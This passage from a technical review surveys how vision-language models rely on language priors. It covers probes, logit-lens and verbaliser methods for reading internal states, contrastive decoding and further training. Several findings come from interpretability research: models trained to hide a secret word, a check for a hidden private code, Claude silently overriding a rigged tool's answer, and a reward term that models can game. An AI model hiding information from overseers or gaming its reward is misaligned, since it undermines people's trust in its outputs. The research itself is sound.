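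The probe's other advantage is that it learns from labelled examples how often each answer letter is right, whereas a model may encode information about the answer but still choose "A" too often. Zhang therefore calibrated the model's output by fitting a small classifier to its scores for the four letters on separate questions. A similar bias probably explains part of the gap between Liao's probe and the model's answers, since the model chose "above" too often.

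The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| What the model had to match | Raw accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | Probe accuracy | Probe minus calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41% | about 43% | 64% | +21.3 points |
| The same point in two views of a scene | 77.0% | 77.8% | 80.4% | +2.6 points |
| The same part of two different objects | 43.8% | 46.0% | 43.3% | −2.7 points |

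The gap was also large for copies of familiar shapes (19 points), so the squiggles' lack of names doesn't explain it. It nearly vanished for the two kinds of real correspondence. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern. All the tasks used the same kind of probe, so the probe's extra power is unlikely to explain a gap that is large only for exact copies.

When both pictures were replaced with grey, the probe scored at most 31.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Another control showed that a separate probe, which used the marked regions, relied mostly on the drawn markers. In InternVL3.5-8B, that probe scored 80.4% on pairs of views with the full pictures and 78.0% when everything except the markers was grey. Zhang therefore removed the markers before measuring what the image tokens contained.

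Zhang then tested whether the model used the information that the main probe had found, by removing the part of the internal state that the probe used or making it two or four times stronger. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than with random edits of the same size. Pushing the state directly towards another letter did change some answers, so the chosen layer could affect the output.

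This is good evidence that the output doesn't rely on the probe's direction at that layer, but two details limit what it shows about the failures. Even a strong push towards another letter changed only 2.8 to 3.8% of the squiggle answers, so the layer had little influence on them. The edits also had no effect on pairs of views of the same scene, which Qwen3-VL-8B usually matched correctly, so the model can answer well without using the information in the form the probe reads.

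### Repairing the comparison

The models failed to match parts of different objects for another reason. The image tokens contained more information about the match than the answer position did, by 14 to 26 points across three models. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang traced the comparison to a small group of attention heads through which the second image's tokens draw on the first image. Spreading or shuffling these heads' attention over the first image lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on exact copies and pairs of views. The same edits to other groups of heads lowered it by at most 7 points.

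Zhang then trained only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 questions about parts of different objects. Accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 43.0% to 71.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35.4% to 60.5% in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy also rose for pairs of views, which were not in the training data.

The repair works, but it is only modest evidence that these heads were the problem. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers gave 67.7% and 58.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on which heads Zhang trained. Spreading a similar number of trainable parameters over all the layers worked better still, at 79.2% and 72.8%. The targeted repair also lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on copies of familiar shapes from 92.6% to 77.6%.

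### A checklist for probes and steering

Investigators can run these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Also calculate the score from always choosing the most common answer, which can be higher. For Liao's above/below questions it is 69%, compared with 63% for shuffled labels. Keep all frames of a scene together when splitting the data.
2. Train a probe on the text alone, using either the words of the question or the states of a text-only model. If it does as well as the original probe, the original score is not evidence that the model used the picture.
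3. Repeat the test with a blank picture and a mismatched one. Retrain the probe on each set of states, because a probe trained on ordinary pictures may fail on grey ones just because the states look unfamiliar. Compare the model's answers item by item, and run the original pictures twice to measure chance changes.
4. Calibrate the model's output on separate questions before comparing it with the probe. If this closes the gap, the model was using the information but favouring certain answers.
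5. Edit the states along the probe's direction and along random directions of the same size, choosing the strength on separate questions. Include an edit that should change the answer, such as a push towards another letter, to confirm that the layer can still affect the output. If steering improves accuracy, repeat it with the blank picture.

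## Reading descriptions from a model's internal states

A probe detects only the property that an investigator chose and labelled in advance. Other methods turn internal states directly into words, so the state for an image patch of blue banana peel might produce "blue", "banana" or something nobody thought to test for. But these methods use language models or parts of them, which can add details that usually accompany the evidence, just as a vision-language model can when it describes a picture.

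### The logit lens on image tokens

The logit lens is the simplest of these tools and needs no training. The investigator takes the state h of one image token after some layer, rescales it as the model rescales its final state (norm), multiplies it by the language head W, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(word | h) = softmax(W norm(h))

The highest-scoring words are the readout for that patch. Repeating this for every patch and keeping only the probability of "cat" gives a map of which parts of the picture the model associates with cats. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that such maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, although earlier work had used them on LLaVA.

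The model may still represent the cat even when the logit lens maps it poorly. Training usually fits the language head only to states at text positions, where the model has to predict the next word. At an image position, the lens therefore shows what the language model would tend to write after that state, which may differ from what the state contains. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give an example from a picture with printed text. At a patch showing the word "couch", the logit lens gave "so" and "potato", and "potato" is a likely word after "couch".

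Esmaeilkhani and Latecki respond by changing the model instead of the lens. They add a loss that raises the probability of "cat" at patches inside a box drawn around the cat and lowers it everywhere else:

loss = − average of log p(cat | h) inside the box − average of log(1 − p(cat | h)) outside it

This gave sharper maps in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, a box around a cat usually contains some carpet, and the loss pushes the carpet patches towards "cat" too. The maps partly reflect the training labels, so they are a poor guide to how the original model stores a picture.

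### Comparing image tokens with words in context

In LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues replaced the language head with a library of stored states. They ran 2.99 million image captions through each language model and saved its states for words in the captions at eight depths. To read an image token, LatentLens finds the five saved states most similar to it in direction and returns their words and the captions they came from. For a patch of a church tower, one match was "clocks" in the caption "large tower with clocks".

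GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted the patch or something else in the picture. With LatentLens, at least one word fitted for 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied. The figure was 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparing image tokens with the language model's input vectors for words. The logit lens did worst in early layers, where it found a fitting word for fewer than 25% of tokens in each of the nine models the researchers had assembled. LatentLens found fitting words for most tokens in the same layers, so the noise came largely from the logit lens rather than the tokens.

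The 68% figure is generous, because only one of the five words has to fit, and it can fit any part of the picture. The candidate words also come from captions, so even a bad match is likely to name something commonly photographed, such as "sky" or "man". The logit lens draws on the whole vocabulary, including punctuation and word fragments. Giving the judge words taken from a different picture would show how often words fit by chance. The rates also ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

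The full captions are less reliable than the matched words. In "large tower with clocks", only the state for "clocks" matched the patch, and the caption describes a different photograph. That state also reflects the rest of the caption, so the tower may be relevant too, but not every word necessarily applies to the patch.

Image tokens entering the language model resembled word states from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, more than those from its first layers. By the middle layers, a word's state reflects its meaning in the sentence more than its spelling. This helps explain why image tokens are hard to interpret using either the input vectors or the language head. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

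### A lens built from text-reading heads

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) kept the language head but converted the image tokens into a form it can decode. They placed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and looked for attention heads whose output favoured the right word. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with an average, the models could no longer do the task. They then forced the same kind of heads to attend to patches without text. When the heads attended to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers".

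A head multiplies whatever it attends to by two learned matrices before passing it on. Feucht and colleagues multiplied each head's two matrices together and added up the results for the chosen heads. The sum is a single matrix L, which gives a new lens:

p(word | h) = softmax(W norm(L h))

This is roughly equivalent to making all the chosen heads attend to one image token and reading what they produce.

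The new lens gave meaningful words from layer 0, where image tokens enter the language model. Across the layers, the highest probability it assigned to an object's name almost perfectly separated photographs with the object from those without it. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the automated judge scored the new lens an average of 40.5 points higher than LatentLens, so the earlier low rate for that model was mostly due to LatentLens rather than the model. On the other models, the two methods performed about equally.

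The new lens was less good at showing where an object was. It scored 0.190 on Qwen3-VL-8B for overlap with the object's true outline, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for the same number of random heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that models store some general information about a picture in arbitrary patches. A word read from one patch is therefore better evidence about the whole picture than about that patch.

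The researchers also tested whether changing these states changes the description. They used an approximate inverse of L to turn words into directions, then removed "ant" from the image tokens and added "iPod". Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a plant stem, with a glossy reddish-brown finish. The colour apparently came from the ant, which suggests that the model combined the new object with the rest of the picture. When the researchers replaced "hare" with "cucumber" in a picture of a snowshoe hare, Qwen3-VL-8B described a "Snowshoe cucumber", which looks more like a swapped word. Each direction comes from the language head's row for the new word, so the edit may partly promote the word itself. The edits are therefore good evidence that these directions can control a description, but weaker evidence about how the model recognised the ant.

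### How the question changes the image tokens

Image tokens can also carry information from the text. In most of these language models, each token can use information from all earlier tokens, so an image token can carry information about the question if the question comes before the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* tests this order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mostly with drawings of coloured shapes.

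Referring to an object in the question added a kind of marker to that object's tokens. The researchers isolated this marker by comparing states for the same object when a question did and did not refer to it. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-VL how many green shapes were in a picture that contained one. Adding the marker to the tokens of a blue cross changed the model's answer from one to two. Such edits worked about 60% of the time on counting questions and almost always on yes-or-no and spatial questions.

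Later layers also strengthened the signals for attributes that the task needed. A prompt to focus on shape or colour strengthened the signal for that attribute in each object. Asking what was to the left of a blue square strengthened the signals for both the colour and the shape of the object there. Signals for colours and shapes that were not in the picture changed little, so the prompts mostly strengthened existing evidence. Still, an investigator who reads a strong "red" signal from one of these tokens can't tell how strong it was when it left the encoder.

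Freezing an object's tokens partway through the network made Qwen2.5-VL less confident in the correct answer, so later processing of those tokens contributes to that confidence. Because freezing stops every later change to the tokens, the drop can't be attributed specifically to the strengthening of attributes.

### Where a readout still reflects the encoder

In the standard design, image tokens at layer 0 depend only on the picture, the encoder and the connector, so a readout at that layer cannot reflect the question, whether the question comes before or after the image. In Qwen3-VL, a layer-0 readout also misses some encoder features, because the model adds more of them over its first three layers.

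After layer 0, the language model mixes the image tokens with each other and with any text before them. When the question came first, probes for the objects it referred to started near chance in early layers and were most accurate in the middle to late ones, so the question's influence builds up with depth. Putting the image before the question prevents this influence in models where each token receives information only from earlier tokens, but the language model can still add its own associations, such as linking a banana's shape to yellow. A readout from a late layer therefore reflects both the encoder and the language model.

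To test whether the question influences the readouts at a chosen layer, an investigator can keep the picture fixed and change the question. If the readouts differ, text has reached the image tokens. If they match, comparing them with the readouts at layer 0 may show what the language model has added, provided that the lens works about equally well at both depths. Even at layer 0, a readout of "yellow" for a banana may reflect the encoder's own association between bananas and yellow, not the colour shown. Encoder-free models have no equivalent of this layer.

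### Language models that describe internal states

Lenses produce single words or borrow existing captions. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to write about the internal states of another model, the target. A vision-language model has essentially the same structure, with a vision encoder as the target, so a verbaliser can make the same errors. If a state encodes only that a text is about an awards ceremony, the verbaliser may add a plausible date and host. The tests for image dependence also apply to verbalisers, with the target's states in place of the image.

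Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers to answer any question about a target's states. The question contains placeholder symbols, one for each state. After the verbaliser's second layer, the researchers add a target state v to the verbaliser's own state h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the verbaliser answered questions about the target's system prompt or about a text's properties, such as its sentiment. In others, it predicted the words just before or after the ones whose states it received.

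The researchers then tried the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, they trained targets on the tastes of fictional people and gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for three downloadable models identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The prompt did not contain the answers, so the gain suggests that oracles can read some of what a target has learned. But most of the answers were wrong, and the oracles had not learned to express doubt, so a user can't tell from the wording which answers are right.

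Anthropic's natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbaliser describes a state in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

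variance explained = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean state

Always guessing the mean state scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two models could earn this reward by developing a private code that only looks like English. To test for that, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

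The initial training also shaped the descriptions. Both models first trained on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and wrote about what a language model reading them "must be thinking about". That stage alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases. It could also make a description sound like a believable train of thought whether or not the target had one.

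### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the target model had just processed. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description included the name of a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. A captioning model makes a similar error when it describes a fork beside a plate and the fork is not in the image.

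Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. False claims that were on topic helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, so a description can score well and still contain invented details.

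The researchers could identify these errors because they had the text to check against. They had no such record for claims about what a model is planning or suspects, so they looked for support from other methods. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool replied. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the answer, which supported this account.

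They also tested a description by editing it. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into states and added the difference to Claude's own state. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

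Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a verbaliser might infer things that the state does not contain. They think this is less likely with a verbaliser than with a model that rereads a whole conversation, because the verbaliser receives only one state.

### What a verbaliser can do without the internal states

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares verbalisers with a text-only baseline, the equivalent of removing the picture. It tests two earlier methods on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts one state from the target into a copy of the same model, without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions using the states of a whole text. In the baseline, the same model receives the original text and the question,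 but no states. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The verbalisers must have used the target's internal states to some extent, because they had no other source for the country mentioned in the text. But once a verbaliser has identified the United States, it can supply "dollar" from its own training. The test therefore can't show whether the target's states contained the answer.

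Li and colleagues confirmed that the states held enough of the text for a model to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's states at one layer, then had ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, the same as LIT's.

### When the verbaliser and the target know different things

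A better test uses facts that only the target was trained on. Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of fictional people. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted common associations with their name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the facts, and in a third they invented both the names and the answers.

LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the names, but 3% when the facts were shuffled. When the verbalisers read states from the target trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target had learned. They described what is usual for such a name, much as a vision-language model may call a blue banana yellow. Both methods scored zero on all six questions when the names and answers were invented, although the target had learned the facts.

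The researchers also reversed the test, giving the verbaliser the invented facts but using an ordinary target that had never seen them. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12 to 50%, depending on the question and method. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the verbaliser had also learned those possible answers in its own training, so even the lucky guesses could not have come from the target.

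Karvonen and colleagues got above-zero results on a similar test, probably because their oracles had more varied training and because their version shuffled ordinary answers such as "pizza", which the oracles could already name. The zero scores on invented answers may partly reflect a lack of words for them. A fact's absence from a verbaliser's description is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks it.

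### Reconstructing the text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an internal state from answering questions about it. One model reconstructs the source text from a single state without access to any question, and another answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A person can then compare the reconstruction with the source.

The researchers first trained the reconstructing model to reproduce short texts. They then had it write several versions of each text and trained it to prefer the better ones. On states from Llama 3.1 8B, this preference training raised the overall score from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier verbaliser. Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and scored this test, which probably favoured the new method.

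A different model judged most of the answers on unfamiliar material, which consisted of harmful requests and one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The researchers also measured how well a model could answer with no text at all and with the full original text:

| Correct answers | No text | Best earlier verbaliser | Reconstruction first | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a harmful request | 7% | 66% | 77% | 99% |
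| Patient's main complaint | 11% | 52% | 51% | 99% |
| Additional clinical finding | 0% | 4% | 12% | 100% |
| Patient's age, within two years | 20% | 39% | 27% | 100% |
| Patient's sex | 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Patient's name | 0% | 9% | 3% | 100% |

During preference training, the reconstructing model got better at reconstructing the overall meaning, but its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%. The "no text" column shows that a model can reach 70% without any text.

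The largest improvement was in the rate of fabrication. The three earlier verbalisers produced a false patient name in 87 to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the new method, which rarely produced the right name either and mostly left the name out. A missing name is much less dangerous than a false one for someone relying on the description. The fabrication rate was already 6% before preference training, so the improvement must come from another part of the method, probably the separation of reading from answering.

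Comparing a reconstruction with the source text can expose invented details, but the investigator usually already has the source text. The comparison doesn't test whether a verbaliser can report what the target model concluded from the text, such as a suspicion absent from its output.

### Reading a picture before it is finished

Verbalisers can also read states from image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained verbalisers to answer questions about the finished picture using states from step 6, 13 or 21 of 28. Some questions were about things the prompt specified, and others were about details it left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was "capital letter a".

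Yamamoto and colleagues compared the verbaliser with a version that received no states, a version that received states from the wrong pictures, and a vision-language model that was given a preview decoded at the same step. The verbaliser did better than all three at every step. Its lead over the vision-language model was especially large at step 6, when the preview was still blurred. They conclude that the states contain information about the finished picture before it becomes visible.

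The comparison with wrong states shows that the verbaliser used the states, but the states carry information about both the prompt and the developing picture. A verbaliser that recovered only "capital letter a" from them could still name a common colour for a letter. Swapping in states from an unrelated picture removes both kinds of information at once. Two other comparisons would separate them. One would give the verbaliser the prompt as text, and the other would give it states from another picture made with the same prompt.

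The existing results offer limited evidence that the descriptions draw on the developing picture. Accuracy on details the prompt left unspecified tended to rise at later steps, while accuracy on details from the prompt stayed about the same. The prompt doesn't change during generation, so the rise probably came from the picture. The evidence is therefore strongest for the later steps and weaker for step 6. The verbalisers' lead over the vision-language model is also partly due to their training on states from 500,000 generations.

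Yamamoto and colleagues then used the verbaliser to steer the generator. They adjusted the generator until the verbaliser gave a high probability to a chosen answer, then checked whether the finished pictures had the chosen attribute. Under a strict limit on how much else in the picture could change, this worked 40.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for an existing steering method and 16.4% when the vision-language model provided the signal instead. The verbaliser had therefore learned something about states that affect the picture, though any particular answer could still be wrong.

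### Controls for a verbaliser

Someone using a verbaliser to read the states of a vision-language model can apply the same controls:

- Run the verbaliser on text alone. For a question about a banana's colour, the text should include the word "banana", because a state that reveals only the object is enough to prompt "yellow". If the text-only answers are just as accurate, the test can't show that the state contained the colour. The state may still have contained it.
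- Leave the states out, or replace them with states from another input. If the answers stay the same, the verbaliser is probably ignoring the states. If they change, it may still be reading only the general topic. Replacing a blue banana's states with a yellow banana's is a stricter test.
- Use a verbaliser that doesn't know the facts in question. Correct answers above the rate of guessing are then good evidence that it read them from the target. Failure is harder to interpret, since the verbaliser may lack the words.
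- Rebuild the state from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description preserves much of the state overall, but it can't vouch for any single claim.
- Change the state according to one claim and check the target's output, using a random change of the same size for comparison. The most convincing edits predict an effect that the edited words don't mention. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference, made odd numbers much more common. A failed edit is less informative, because the target may use the information at another layer or position.

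## Reducing reliance on language priors, and checking that it worked

When a model relies too heavily on its language prior, developers can change how it chooses each word or train it further. Either change can raise a benchmark score without improving how the model uses images.

### Contrastive decoding

Comparing a word's score with and without the image can guide a model while it writes, as well as show afterwards where its words came from. In contrastive decoding, the system runs the model twice at every position, with the same text each time but with a usable picture only in the first run. It then combines the two raw scores that the language head gives each word:

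new score = (1 + α) × score with image − α × score without image

The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brought this technique from text-only models to vision-language models. Its method, VCD, adds noise to the picture for the second run. In the paper's example photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less likely as the noise increases, while "yellow" and "green" become more likely.

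Here is an invented example with a blue banana, three possible words and α = 1:

| Word | Score with image | Score with noise | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 59.6% | 7.6% |
| blue | 3.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 40.0% | 92.4% |
| violin | −1.0 | −9.0 | 7.0 | 0.4% | excluded |

"Violin" gets the highest new score only because it went from almost impossible to very unlikely. VCD prevents this with a plausibility limit, which keeps a word only if its probability with the image is at least a tenth of the most likely word's. Here the cutoff is 6.0%.

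Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, leave the picture out of the second run instead of adding noise. The simpler version of their method fixes α at 1. The other, NoLan-Plus, makes the correction stronger when the picture has little effect on the model's predictions:

α = 0.8 × (1 + tanh(1 ÷ γ))

Here γ is the KL divergence between the two runs, averaged over both directions, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, so the strength varies between 0.8 and 1.6. The second run slows decoding. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, NoLan-Plus took 37% more time per token than ordinary decoding, and VCD took 65% more.

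An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 motivated NoLan. Ren and colleagues took POPE questions that the model had answered wrongly and tested whether its vision encoder, CLIP, could answer them by matching the picture to the words "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was right on 83% of these questions. They also found that removing the picture changed the model's predictions less when its answer was wrong (a KL divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20). They conclude that invented objects come mainly from the language model's prior.

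The encoder result is much weaker than it looks. The published precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%. Most of the model's errors were missed objects rather than invented ones. When the object was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The divergence result is ambiguous because a picture changes the answer little both when the prior overrides it and when the encoder passes on little information about the object.

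### The dispute over the gains

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding raises POPE scores for two reasons unrelated to better perception.

The first is a shift towards "yes". A noisy picture made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often, so subtracting the noisy run's outputs pushed its answers towards "yes". That helped on COCO photographs, where the model said "yes" too rarely. On a set where it already said "yes" 54% of the time, VCD raised that rate to 63% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

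The second reason is how the system picks a word. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. In one of their examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The plausibility limit prevents this error by removing "yes", regardless of the contrast's effect.

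NoLan appeared ten months later and still used sampling as its baseline. The table combines the two studies' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs. Each cell gives accuracy, with the rate of "yes" answers in brackets. The "yes" rates in the first two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Absent objects in the questions | Sampling | NoLan-Plus | Greedy, no contrast | Greedy with VCD |
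|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 83.3% (39.5%) | 87.0% (39.1%) | 87.1% (39.2%) | 88.6% (46.4%) |
| Common objects | 81.9% (40.9%) | 85.6% (40.5%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) |
| Likely in the scene | 79.0% (43.8%) | 83.6% (42.7%) | 83.6% (42.6%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |

NoLan-Plus and plain greedy decoding have almost identical accuracy and "yes" rates. NoLan has no plausibility limit, but its formula also sharpens the probabilities, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. For this model on this benchmark, a user could get the same improvement just by turning sampling off.

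The NoLan-Plus results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit the first explanation better. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.6%, and the share of "yes" answers rose from about 34% to 45%. The published figures imply that the model found 236 more of the 1,500 objects that were present, but also wrongly reported 96 absent objects, up from 8, even though the method is meant to reduce invented objects.

Yin and colleagues also tested sham remedies. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the questions with random objects from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD. In captioning, where a bias toward "yes" can't help, adding VCD to greedy decoding raised the share of captions containing an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

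### Telling better vision from a shifted threshold

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how VCD shifted LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to individual POPE questions. They used the questions the model had answered "yes", 3,453 correctly and 257 wrongly. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the right ones unchanged. VCD pushed both groups towards "yes" by nearly the same amount, and 96.5% of the wrong answers moved in that direction. The size of the push distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.523).

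They then replaced the correction with a single constant, applied to every question regardless of the picture. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. Choosing the constant by its score on the same questions slightly inflated its accuracy, but a constant that carries no information about any picture should not have come close to the contrastive methods.

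Bendre and colleagues' evidence on captions is more mixed. With sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object. VCD barely changed this (57.2%), the plausibility limit alone lowered it to 53.4%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 50.0%. They also report that the corrections raised the scores of invented objects more often than they lowered them, and conclude that the corrections contain no information about whether an object is invented. But softmax depends only on differences between scores, so raising an invented word's score doesn't make the word more likely if the scores of competing words rise more. One of the three methods, SID, which gives the second run only the least informative image tokens, raised the scores of real objects by 0.85 on average and those of invented objects by 0.27. This suggests that SID's corrections contain some useful information, though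 its captions still contained more invented objects than those from greedy decoding. VCD raised the scores of invented objects more than those of real ones, by an average of 0.45 compared with 0.21.

A few measurements would separate the two explanations for any new method:

- Use the same decoding rule with and without the contrast, preferably greedy.
- Compute the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores for every question, and measure how well it separates present from absent objects (AUROC) before and after the correction. Adding a constant cannot change this figure, because it leaves the questions in the same order. If the figure rises, the method has added information or made better use of it.
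- Include a set on which the model already says "yes" too often. A uniform push towards "yes" will lower accuracy there.
- Count the answers that the method corrects and the ones it spoils, as Yin and colleagues also recommend.

### Training on preferred answers

Further training can target a specific fault. Khayatan and colleagues, whose HalluScope benchmark includes questions about things like the logo on a cap that isn't there, developed a remedy called HalluVL-DPO. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question about the same picture, one supported by the picture and one not. They produced many of these pairs by giving the model a true or false hint about which objects were present and collecting its answers. Using the model's own answers kept the examples close to its usual style.

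Training minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −w × log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected))

Each r is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls as r for the preferred answer rises relative to r for the rejected one. The weight w ranges from 1 for near-paraphrases to 3 for pairs that clearly disagree about whether an object is there.

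The models changed after training on 20,000 examples with synthetic pictures. CP-Bench is another benchmark of questions that assume an object is present, and the assumption is sometimes correct.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a false assumption (HalluScope) | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.0% → 82.8% |
| Rejects a false assumption (CP-Bench) | 0.5% → 73.5% | 19.2% → 75.0% |
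| Accepts a true assumption (CP-Bench) | 100% → 72.4% | 88.0% → 69.6% |
| Recognises an object that is present | 94.9% → 84.3% | 93.3% → 92.0% |
| Captions with an invented object | 53% → 14.8% | 37.8% → 19.4% |

The drawback, shown in the third row, is that after training both models failed about three in ten of the questions whose assumption was true. But both also got better at telling true assumptions from false ones, rather than only disagreeing more often. A model that rejected assumptions at random would average 50% over the two CP-Bench rows, however often it rejected them, whereas LLaVA's average rose from 50% to 73% and Qwen's from 54% to 72%. Running the same questions with blank pictures would show whether the models learned to check the picture or to distrust certain kinds of question.

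### Rewarding answers that depend on the picture

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a correct guess from the text gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues examined 200 errors made by a model trained this way and traced 67% of them to misreading the picture (*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, 2025).

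Their method, PAPO, adds a second goal. It takes the answer that the model wrote, hides a large part of the picture (60% of the patches, for example), and recomputes the answer's probability. Training then favours a large difference between the two runs:

goal = reward for correct answers + γ × KL(with picture ‖ with masked picture)

In this formula, γ sets the weight of the new term. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) describes a related method that measures the divergence token by token and blocks attention to the image instead of supplying a blank image.

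Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and 30.5% fewer perception errors. The 17.5% gain comes from a comparison with a training run that collapsed, and the other four gains are between 4.4 and 5.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 58.8% to 61.7% with the more standard of the two algorithms they tried. More than half of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

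The added term is also easy to exploit. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can increase it by making its predictions for the masked picture wildly different, without reading the full picture any better. This sometimes made training collapse, which Wang and colleagues prevented by penalising high entropy (spread-out predictions) for both the full and the masked picture. Even when training is stable, the term rewards dependence on the picture for every question, including general-knowledge questions such as what colour bananas *usually* are, which a model should answer the same way with the picture masked.

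### Training models to report a missing picture

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the picture could not support an answer. They first trained the connector to match questions with the right pictures, then trained the model on 3,000 questions, each paired with the four kinds of picture used in their tests. The target was the normal answer when the picture was right, and a sentence declining to answer and explaining why when it was black or wrong.

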